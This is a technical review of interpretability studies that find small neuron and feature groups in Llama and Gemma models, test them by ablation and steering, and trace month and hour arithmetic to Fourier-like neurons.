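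Other groups are less robust than the one for "an". One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text. For example, it helps the model complete "should check the" with "Delta" when a file called Delta.exe has appeared before. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37, so the group depends heavily on that neuron. Shilov and colleagues expect groups to be organised in different ways, with some performing successive steps and others repeating the same effect in several layers.

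### How many predictions the groups explain

At least one group passes all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This coverage falls to 8.7% if a single group has to pass in four or more layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve or more. These figures allow groups of up to 128 neurons. With a limit of 16, coverage is 6.7% for one layer and 2.5% for eight. A few functions are very common. Ten groups from a single run of the Leiden algorithm, including the one for "an", cover about 1.5% of all prompts.

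Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", by which they mean partially explained. In the one-layer case, the MLPs in the model's 31 other layers keep working, and so does all the attention. The group for "an" accounts for the vowel at the start of "essential", but not for the model's preference for that word over "important" or "integral", which fit "an" equally well. So the 10.3% is a share of predictions in which a small group does an identifiable part of the computation. Such groups must account for a much smaller share of the model's whole computation.

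The edits also change activations only at the final token. One group detects the plural ending "-s". Switching it off on a prompt ending in "some NGOs" makes the model continue as if the noun were singular. In a longer prompt such as "some NGOs in the city", the same neurons may detect the plural at "NGOs", and attention may carry that information to later tokens. The tests would miss this because they only change activations at "city". Shilov and colleagues regard the final token as a reasonable place to start.

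The paper's random baseline of about 3% comes from shuffled groups in the smaller run, which used 852,263 test prompts. Real groups reached 9.9% in that run, so the difference in scale probably matters little. The smaller run also makes it less likely that coverage depends on the roughly 416,000 prompts in the large held-out set that came from sources the researchers added with small groups in mind. It was tested only on web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and its coverage was nearly the same.

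The shuffled baseline covers only the one-layer criterion. Chance might account for much less than 3% of prompts when a group has to pass in twelve layers, but there is no shuffled baseline for that criterion to confirm it.

### What the groups do

To classify the functions they had found, Shilov and colleagues took 5,281 groups that had each passed on at least ten held-out prompts. For each group, they gave another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, up to 100 of the group's prompts, along with Llama's predictions before and after removing the group. GPT-5.6 Terra then chose a label from a list the researchers had written. The table gives each type's share of the groups and of the prompts those groups explain.

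| Type of function | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Promote "each" when "other" should follow |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Hold down the word "fraction" |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | Close a parenthesis |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Promote football vocabulary |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | Finish "arch" as "archives" |
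| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | Copy a name from earlier in the text |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Choose "is" or "are" after "there" |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | No common pattern |

Grammar groups are rare, but each covers many prompts because articles and verb forms come up constantly. Topic groups are more common, but each covers fewer prompts. Retrieval and computation groups, including those for arithmetic, make up a small share of both the groups and the prompts covered. So the evidence for small reusable groups is strongest for local choices, such as finishing a stock phrase or closing a bracket, and much weaker for anything that resembles reasoning.

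Removing a group can also make a word more likely. Two neurons in layer 29 lower the probability of the word "fraction". On a prompt ending "we could conceivably give", the probability of "fractions" is 21% in the intact model and 74% without the two neurons. These neurons correct a bias in the rest of the model, so their function is hard to guess from the texts on which they are active.

Groups that promote or suppress single tokens cluster in the last layers of the range. Sub-word completion groups are most common in layer 0, where the model may still be assembling words from fragments. Grammar groups are more common from layer 18 onwards, although the six neurons for "an" are all in earlier layers.

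The labels are rough. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Terra to choose one main label per group and that the group was necessary and sufficient on the examples. They also told it how often to expect two of the labels, based on a manual review of 1,378 groups, so the proportions in the table are not fully independent of the researchers' earlier conclusions. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and treat only the coverage figures as quantitative evidence.

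For most groups, the 8,000-prompt experiment also has no equivalent. A label such as "closes parentheses" comes from prompts on which the group passes, so it doesn't show how many other closing parentheses the model produces without the group's help. Shilov and colleagues point out that many functions have unclear boundaries, unlike the rule for "an", and that checking each by hand would take too long.

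### Many attempts to pass

A prompt counts as explained if any group passes in any of the layer sets the researchers try. For each group, they list the layers that contain its members and test every run of consecutive entries in that list. A group with members in six layers gives 21 runs, and one with members in twelve gives 78. The researchers test thousands of groups this way, so some will pass by chance.

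One standard correction for repeated attempts is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, as Shi and colleagues do when they test several connections in a circuit. That correction does not work here because 0.7 and 0.2 are fixed cut-offs with no error rate attached. The shuffled groups provide a similar check, since the researchers tested them on the same prompts in the same way. The shuffled groups' coverage was 2.9%, about three-tenths of the real groups' coverage, so repeated attempts cannot explain most of the result.

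The 2.9% may not all be luck. If one neuron has a large effect by itself, as in the copying group, a shuffled group that contains it could pass even if the other five neurons are irrelevant. The comparison therefore measures how much the right other neurons add, which is the evidence a claim about groups needs. As another kind of check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network that has random weights or is only partly trained. This would show how many groups the pipeline finds where there is little or nothing to find.

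A group can also pass the tests without being the only possible explanation for the behaviour. The same paper warns of overdetermination, where several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour independently. The six neurons for "an" are a small example. On the 100 test prompts, the members in layers 5 and 14 preserve the prediction almost as well as all six, and those in layers 5 and 12 come close, so the tests don't single out one set of neurons within the group.

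### What it means to set a neuron to zero

All three tests switch neurons off by setting them to zero, and Shilov and colleagues do not discuss this choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours using the neuron's average activation, or its activation on another prompt, because zero is arbitrary and can put a model in an unfamiliar state. Both replacements remove the information that differs between prompts and keep whatever is constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a third option, searching for the best constant. The choice can alter results. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so disruptive that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

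A way to calculate how far zero lies from a neutral value comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They use pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. Suppose a neuron's activation is a on the statement in question and b on its partner. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v) / (b − a), where m = (a + b) / 2

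A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model has read. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. If a neuron's activation is 1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which only removes the information. If the activations are 3 and 1, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for "false" and gives the model a strong signal for the wrong answer.

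Averages do not fully solve the problem. In the second case, an average of 2 would be neutral for this pair. But if another pair has activations of 4 and 3.9, the same average gives a dose of −39, because the dose depends on how much the two activations differ. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1 in their own data when using averages.

The result for "an" may contain an overshoot of this kind. Suppose vowel-initial words would have a fifth of the probability if the model had no information about the article. Losing that information would then make them about five times less likely, a KL of about 1.6. The actual median was 4.99, or a factor of 147, so the model seems to predict the next word as if the article were "a". Setting the neurons to zero could itself signal "a". Alternatively, the model might treat every such article as "a" by default, and the six neurons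 correct this when the article is "an". The neurons' usual activations after "a" would help to decide between these explanations. If they are close to zero, then zero is a normal value for these neurons and there is no overshoot.

The sufficiency result is harder to attribute to the model being in an unusual state, because the prediction stays the same with more than 86,000 neurons set to zero, as long as ten remain active. Any general disruption from the zeros would make it harder for a group to pass the sufficiency test, which would lower coverage, but it would raise coverage in the two necessity tests. Only a rerun with average activations would show the net effect on the 10.3%.

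Related work on other models is somewhat reassuring. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed sets of neurons from five models on six tasks, from addition to school science questions. They first set the neurons to zero, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with averages instead. However, they did not use Shilov's groups or thresholds.

### Later layers can hide an effect

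Removing part of a model sometimes does less damage than expected because other parts seem to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another attention layer's effect grew. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar changes across several model families and sizes. The compensation varied from prompt to prompt and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the original effect.

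A group could therefore contribute to a prediction and still fail Shilov's necessity test, because later layers make up for its absence. Coverage would then be too low. A necessity score of 0.3 would not show that the group contributes nothing in the intact model.

Ahmad and colleagues think that this "self-repair" may involve no repair. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Many units in later layers, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, were already pushing the verdict the other way while the model was intact. When they weakened the signal from the main neurons, the counterweights pushed back less, which looks like compensation if one only compares the model before and after.

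To test this, they set the main neurons to a range of doses and measured each later unit's contribution to the verdict. If a unit switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. If it always responded in proportion, the contribution would follow a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. γ was negative in 52 of these, which makes them counterweights, while the other 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from units the researchers chose because they promote or suppress words to do with truth, so the finding may not apply to compensation in general. If it does, the size of a necessity score depends on both the signal lost when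 the group is removed and the opposition lost with it.

### Whether a group does anything else

A group can be necessary for one function because it is necessary for many. Li and Subramani therefore also check whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether removing them hurts that task more than others.

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks recurred across a task's examples but were not specific to that task. With one of the two attribution methods, removing the parts linked to a different task did almost as much damage as removing the task's own parts, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points. But few neurons recurred. Those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example.

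This seems to conflict with the finding that the same six neurons serve thousands of prompts ending in "an", but the two studies select neurons very differently. Li and Subramani keep the top 10% for each example, more than 20,000 neurons, and many of these probably have tiny effects that vary with the wording. Shilov and colleagues keep 150. "Answer a science question" is also a far broader task than "follow 'an' with a vowel", and may involve different knowledge each time.

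The main evidence that the group of six neurons for "an" is specific to that word is that 99.7% of the prompts on which the group is both necessary and sufficient end in "an". But this count can miss other predictions the group helps with. If one of them also needed hundreds of other neurons, the group would fail the sufficiency test and the count would exclude that prompt. Switching the six neurons off on ordinary text that does not end in "an" would show how much else depends on them.

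## Steering with groups of neurons and groups of learned features

Steering is a more demanding test of a group than ablation, which shows what a model loses without it. If a group represents Nigeria, amplifying it should make the model answer about Nigeria even when the question is about China. Researchers with different views of what a group should consist of have tried such edits. Arora and colleagues used neurons, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used SAE features.

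### Neurons or learned features

The argument for steering with features starts from superposition. If a neuron helps to store several unrelated features, doubling its activation changes all of them at once, and changing a group of such neurons combines the side effects of changing each one. Anthropic's summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, called uninterpretable neurons a "serious roadblock" to understanding models. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, still recommend sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, for separating the features.

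Tests with people support this view for image networks. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 481 participants to test whether people could recognise what a unit's most activating images had in common and then spot the same pattern in new images. People did better with learned directions than with neurons, especially in deeper layers. Evidence from language models is less one-sided, since Ye and colleagues found that neurons and SAE features score in a similar range.

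The main objection to features is that an SAE only approximates the model. Suppose two activations are 2.0 and 1.0, and the SAE reconstructs them as 1.8 and 1.1. A researcher who continues the computation from the reconstruction loses the remainder, 0.2 and −0.1. Adding the remainder back restores the original activations exactly, but part of the computation then depends on numbers that no feature describes. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga explains that a remainder that matters a great deal to a circuit is a sign that the SAE has missed relevant features.

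Arora and colleagues also object that SAE features can split into narrower ones or absorb one another. For instance, a "country" feature might not activate on the word "China" because a separate China feature does. They add that using SAEs to follow a model through training takes extra computation, whereas the model's neurons are always available and leave no reconstruction error.

Groups are still needed when using features. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that some SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, occur together in clusters, especially when the SAE has few features.

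Some researchers look for a middle way between editing whole neurons and training a large dictionary of features. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues (2026) edit a neuron only while its activation is in the range associated with the target concept, which damaged other concepts much less than masking the whole neuron did. *ICA Lens* uses independent component analysis to find readable directions without training such a dictionary.

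### Two scores for a circuit

To address part of this dispute, Arora and colleagues measured how many units of each kind it takes to reproduce a behaviour. They used a benchmark that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, in which the model has to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other form.

| Pattern | Sentence and verb | Partner and verb |
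|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

For each pattern, the researchers ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then tested circuits of many sizes on 40 new pairs, measuring how far the score of the correct verb form exceeded the score of the wrong one. This lead is the basis for two scores:

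faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit intact − lead with no unit intact) / (normal lead − lead with no unit intact)

completeness = (lead with everything except the circuit intact − lead with no unit intact) / (normal lead − lead with no unit intact)

Each unit that is not intact is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

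Suppose the lead is normally 4 and falls to 0.5 when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.94. If the lead is 0.85 when only the circuit's units are set to their averages, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.1.

The two scores correspond roughly to Shilov's sufficiency and necessity tests. However, they measure only one verb form's lead over the other, so a circuit could score perfectly even if the model's other predictions changed. When the units are neurons, the attention layers keep working. Subtracting the lead that remains with no neuron intact removes what attention achieves without the neurons, but the circuit still relies on attention to carry the subject's number to the verb.

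### Why circuits of neurons can be small

Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP-output coordinates, because the output projection spreads each neuron's activation over nearly all of the output's 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a single neuron carries the information that the subject is singular. A circuit made of activations needs only that neuron. After the projection, the same information is a small change in thousands of coordinates, each of which also contains contributions from the layer's other neurons. A researcher would have to keep most of those coordinates to preserve it.

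The attribution scores fit this explanation. Neuron activations had more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few neurons accounted for more of the effect. The top-scoring neurons also came from many layers, while the top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

Earlier studies that compared neurons with SAE features had used MLP outputs as the "neurons", and much of the features' apparent advantage came from that choice. Circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller, but Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the attribution method.

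The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original. It calculates the gradient at each step and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. The researchers used ten steps, each requiring a backward pass to compute the gradient. The result can be noisy in a deep model.

RelP, the alternative, needs one backward pass. It calculates gradients as if some of the model's nonlinear steps were fixed:

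- Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. RelP treats that divisor as a constant.
- The SiLU function in a gated neuron multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP fixes the factor at its value on the current prompt.
- Attention takes a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. RelP fixes the weights.

With these quantities fixed, most of the model becomes linear, and in a linear calculation the contributions add up exactly to the result. The multiplication inside a gated neuron remains nonlinear. Suppose the neuron's two readings of the residual stream are 4 and 3 and the fixed factor is 0.5, so its activation is 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. Both readings scale with the stream, so the activation scales with the square of the stream. Multiplying the input by the gradient therefore gives 12, twice the actual activation, and RelP corrects this by halving the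 gradient.

A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the singular sentence and −1 on the plural one, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the lead, the score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The researchers used RelP only to rank the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model with all its nonlinear steps.

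With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. Activations also outperformed outputs when the researchers ranked neurons without partner sentences and when they set unused neurons to zero instead of their average. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

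In a larger circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the top neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, the top neurons are in very late layers and encode whether the verb should be singular or plural.

These results show that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, but they don't show that each neuron is easy to understand. A list of 200 neurons also doesn't explain how they interact. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

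### Steering the steps from Dallas to Austin

The second experiment uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had traced these steps in another model in 2025 using learned features. Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions to look for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions.

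For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers. Each neuron had an automatic description of what activates it. The researchers chose 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They steered a cluster by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number α:

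new activation = α × original activation

An α of 1 leaves the cluster's activity unchanged, 0 switches it off, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses its sign. Because α only rescales existing activity, a neuron at zero stays at zero. So the method can strengthen or suppress a step in the model's reasoning, but it can't insert a new state or city by itself.

For each cluster, the researchers report the result at one α between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", and the changes matched the clusters' labels. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

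They then tested one neuron from "say a capital" on all 50 questions. This neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They varied α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the questions, though they don't give an exact rate.

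The single-neuron result is stronger evidence because it covers the whole set of questions. The cluster results come from one question, with neurons selected by hand and α chosen separately for each cluster. They show that a few neurons can redirect the answer in a sensible way, but they don't give a success rate. The cluster labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Supporters of learned features would expect individual neurons not to be specific to one concept.

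### Building components from features

Deng and colleagues look for groups of features using pre-trained SAEs, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE describes the residual stream at one layer with 16,384 features. They start from a single prompt. For China's capital, the prompt is three short sentences giving the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by the unfinished sentence "The capital city of China is".

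The search has four steps:

1. In each layer, select every feature that is among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, since these are usually too general to interpret, and then remove any feature left without a link.
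4. Treat each remaining set of linked features as a "component".

To find out which components matter, the researchers set each component's features to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Usually only two or three components had a large effect.

The researchers then chose components by hand to represent each concept, such as China, and each relation, such as "capital city". The automatic descriptions of the features often didn't help. No component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For country facts, the researchers therefore looked at how ablating a component changed the predictions. For the other tasks, they combined several components that seemed relevant.

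Many components were stable across questions. For example, the top China components were identical for the capital and currency prompts. For country facts and translation, the researchers kept only the features shared by a concept's components across relations or by a relation's components across concepts. Most country components began in the first layer, while those for the capital, currency and language relations were in the last quarter to half of the model.

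### Replacing China with Nigeria

To steer the model, Deng and colleagues set the components for the concept or relation in the prompt to zero. They then raised each feature in the target component by a fixed share of the highest activation they had recorded for it. If a Nigeria feature had reached 40 and the share was 0.1, they would add 4. They tested these edits on questions such as "What is the capital city of China? Answer directly (two words max)," which were worded differently from the prompts they had used to find the components.

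The table shows ablations first, then replacements.

| Question | Edit | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | None | Beijing 97% |
| Capital of China | Remove China | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% |
| Capital of China | Remove "capital" | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| Language of China | Replace China with Nigeria | English 71%, Yoruba 5.6% |
| Language of China | Replace "language" with "capital" | Beijing 96% |
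| Currency of China | Replace both, aiming for Nigeria's capital | Abuja 70%, Lagos 25% |
| Currency of China | Replace both, aiming for Nigeria's language | English 96% |

Without the China component, the model still names a capital city but no longer ties it to China. It gives no clear answer without the "capital" component. Adding the Nigeria component makes the model answer the original question for Nigeria instead of China. English is Nigeria's official language, and Yoruba is another major language there.

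The last two rows are the most informative because neither the country nor the fact in the answer comes from the question. The researchers change the country and the fact separately, and the model combines them. The method can still fail: when they steered from China's language to Nigeria's capital, the model ranked "Lagos" above "Abuja", and its full answer named both cities.

Deng and colleagues repeated such replacements for ten countries, eleven English words to be translated into Spanish, French or German, and eight verbs. The unedited model answered every question correctly. They counted an edit as successful if the model's answer fit the new concept, relation or both.

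| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

A few country swaps would count as successes even if the edit did nothing, because both countries have the same correct answer. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the answer key lists English as the main language of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. These overlaps affect 12 of the 270 possible concept swaps, about 4%, which is too few to explain the result. In Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

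The size of the edit matters more. This table gives the success rate for changing the concept at different strengths.

| Strength | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 75% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers chose the best strength for each task using the same cases on which they report success, so success might be lower with a strength chosen in advance. Changing the relation was less sensitive to strength, at least in translation, where success stayed above 90% at every strength from 0.20 to 0.45.

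Deng and colleagues also steered with only the single feature that had the largest effect for each concept and relation. On country facts, this succeeded 83% of the time for the concept, 83% for the relation and 75% for both. Using whole components raised these rates by 13, 10 and 15 percentage points, respectively. The single features would have been at a disadvantage if the researchers kept the strengths they had tuned for whole components, because one feature may need a higher strength. Still, a single unit can produce much of the effect, as with Arora's neuron in layer 23.

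### Why changes to verbs often failed

The verb task had five relations: synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalisation and first letter. Changing the relation succeeded 23% of the time on average, but the rate was 81% for the first letter, 31% for capitalisation, and zero for the other three. Tuning the strength separately for each relation raised the rate for the past tense to only about 3% and left synonyms and antonyms at zero.

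Deng and colleagues think the successful components work because they promote a recognisable set of tokens, such as city names or German words. No such set exists for synonyms. The synonym of "break" has little in common with the synonym of "like", so a component would have to transform the verb in the prompt instead of promoting particular words. The same applies to the past tense, since almost every verb has one. Attention heads may handle these relations, in which case groups of residual-stream features would be a poor way to control them.

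Some errors suggest that a component represented something other than its label. When the researchers tried to steer the model towards the past tense of "sink", it answered "sought" to a question about "break" and "slid" to one about "hide". The "sink" component may partly represent words beginning with "s". When they steered towards capitalisation, the model sometimes produced strings of capitalised words, such as "The Word, The Word", as if the component controlled the style of the whole answer.

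Removing the verb components also lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks, to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation. Removing the country components left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. So some failures in the verb task probably come from general damage to the model, which fits the finding that many of the failed answers were unintelligible or unrelated to the question.

In the country task, most wrong answers were at least partly right. The model typically gave the right kind of fact for the wrong country, often the one named in the question. This suggests that the component had the intended meaning but was too weak to outweigh the prompt.

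### What a correlation over one prompt can show

In such a short text, a correlation above 0.9 is not strong evidence that two features belong together. The China prompt has about 32 tokens, and "China" appears only once. Suppose a feature in one layer has an activation of 12 at "China" and zero everywhere else, and a feature in the next layer has an activation of 3 there and zero elsewhere. Their correlation is exactly 1, and it would be even if the first feature represented China and the second represented words beginning with "Ch". A longer text containing "Chile" and "cheese" would distinguish them, because only the second feature would activate on those words. An accidental correlation like this could explain why "sink" led to other words beginning with "s".

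There are also many chances for such a coincidence. With five features at each of 32 tokens, a layer can have up to 160 features, so there can be up to 25,600 pairs of features between two neighbouring layers.

Another problem is that the residual stream is a running sum, so information that enters in layer 3 will often still be present in layer 4. If the SAEs at both layers have a feature for that information, the two features will be almost perfectly correlated. A component that runs through nearly every layer, as the one for China does, could therefore be the same piece of information recorded many times. Calling it a module suggests that its features work together, which the correlation doesn't establish.

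Comparing prompts removes some accidental links. When the researchers keep the features that the China components share, they exclude any feature that matters only because of how the currency question is worded. They did not take this step for verbs, where components specific to each verb and relation worked best.

The interventions are therefore the main evidence for the components. They used new wording and changed answers in predictable ways, which a group of unrelated features would be unlikely to do. They also show that the reconstruction error is tolerable for simple country questions, since Deng and colleagues continued the computation from the edited SAE's output without adding the error back. But the results depend on the set of learned features. When the researchers repeated the translation task with transcoders, which learn features that approximate an MLP's computation, only about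 27% of the edits succeeded.

### How steering compares with prompting

Anyone who wants the answer "Abuja" can ask for the capital of Nigeria, so steering would be more useful in practice if it controlled a model better than an instruction in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) say in *Steer Like the LLM* that methods that edit activations often do worse than prompting.

They think one reason is that common steering methods don't reproduce what a prompt does inside the model. An instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Suppose a 20-token answer needs a push of 8 at two tokens and none at the rest. A constant push of 1 is too weak at those two tokens, and a constant push of 8 disturbs the other 18. The narrow range of strengths that worked for Deng and colleagues could have a similar cause, although they did not test this.

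Heyman and Vandeputte therefore train small models to imitate the effects of successful prompts by estimating how strong the edit should be at each token. On three benchmarks, this worked better than existing ways of editing activations, especially when they compared only fluent, coherent answers. It also compared favourably with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and on tests that give the model a particular persona.

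The success of steering also depends on which activations are used to build the signal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports experiments on three instruction-trained models and four families of tasks. The researchers kept the edit the same and changed only the text and token positions from which they took the activations, and success changed substantially. The best signals came from the point where the model was about to produce or continue the desired behaviour. The presence of that behaviour in the source text did not by itself explain success. A group that is active when the model reads about Nigeria may therefore steer the model less effectively than one that is active when it is about to answer with a fact about Nigeria.

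Neither group study directly compares steering with prompting. Arora and colleagues compare their edited model with the unedited one, and Deng and colleagues compare whole components with single features. A fair test would give the unedited model the question about China with an instruction to answer as if it were about Nigeria, then compare the instruction's success rate and effect on other tasks with those of the edit.

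## How numbers in a prompt activate arithmetic neurons and unrelated ones

A number in a prompt can activate neurons that calculate with it and neurons that link its digits to something unrelated. Calculation is easier to study because a sum has one right answer, so researchers can work out what a neuron should do to help produce that answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer.

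### August plus six

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" by addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Llama also represents the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, so it could in principle have moved halfway round that circle instead.

They located this step with distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then copied only that part of the stream from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. If they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, the model should answer "December". These swaps at the last token worked more than 95% of the time just before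 the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months was about 80 points lower, but copying the answer worked almost every time. The layer-18 MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into one result. The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

When the result of "6+8=" was copied into questions about months, Llama answered "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The extra 100 may appear because month questions never need a hundreds digit. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying from wrongly answered questions still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the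 model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

### Adding with angles

Layer 18 represents a sum as several angles, each of which completes a full turn after a fixed count, called its period. With a period of 10, every step of 1 turns the angle by 36 degrees, so 2, 12 and 22 share an angle and the angle gives the last digit. Researchers call these Fourier features, after the mathematician who showed how to build complicated functions from waves of different periods. Llama uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles are:

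| Period | 18 | 4 | 22 | Gap between 22 and 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 18° |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 3.6° |

In every row, the angles for 18 and 4 add up to the angle for 22, after subtracting 360° if the total exceeds that. The period of 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle, but 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. The period of 2 puts 22 and 23 on opposite sides of the circle but gives 22 and 24 the same angle. Together, the periods give the number's rough size and exact digit.

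Gated neurons are well suited to adding angles, because each multiplies two readings of the residual stream. The rule for the cosine of a sum needs exactly such products:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 18 and 4 at period 10, this gives 0.31 × (−0.81) − (−0.95) × 0.59 = 0.31, the cosine of 72°. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, one reading responds to starting hours divisible by 5, and the other responds when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. In plain sums such as "18+4=", however, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers. The formula shows that products can compute the cosine for a sum, but the neurons only partly follow it.

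Feucht and colleagues picked out the 28 neurons by their value vectors. For each neuron in the layer, they calculated

write score = length of the part of the value vector inside the answer directions / length of the whole vector

A score of 1 means that the neuron's output lies entirely within the answer directions. With 16 answer directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector would score about 0.06. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons in the three smaller sets are also in the addition set, except for one hours neuron.

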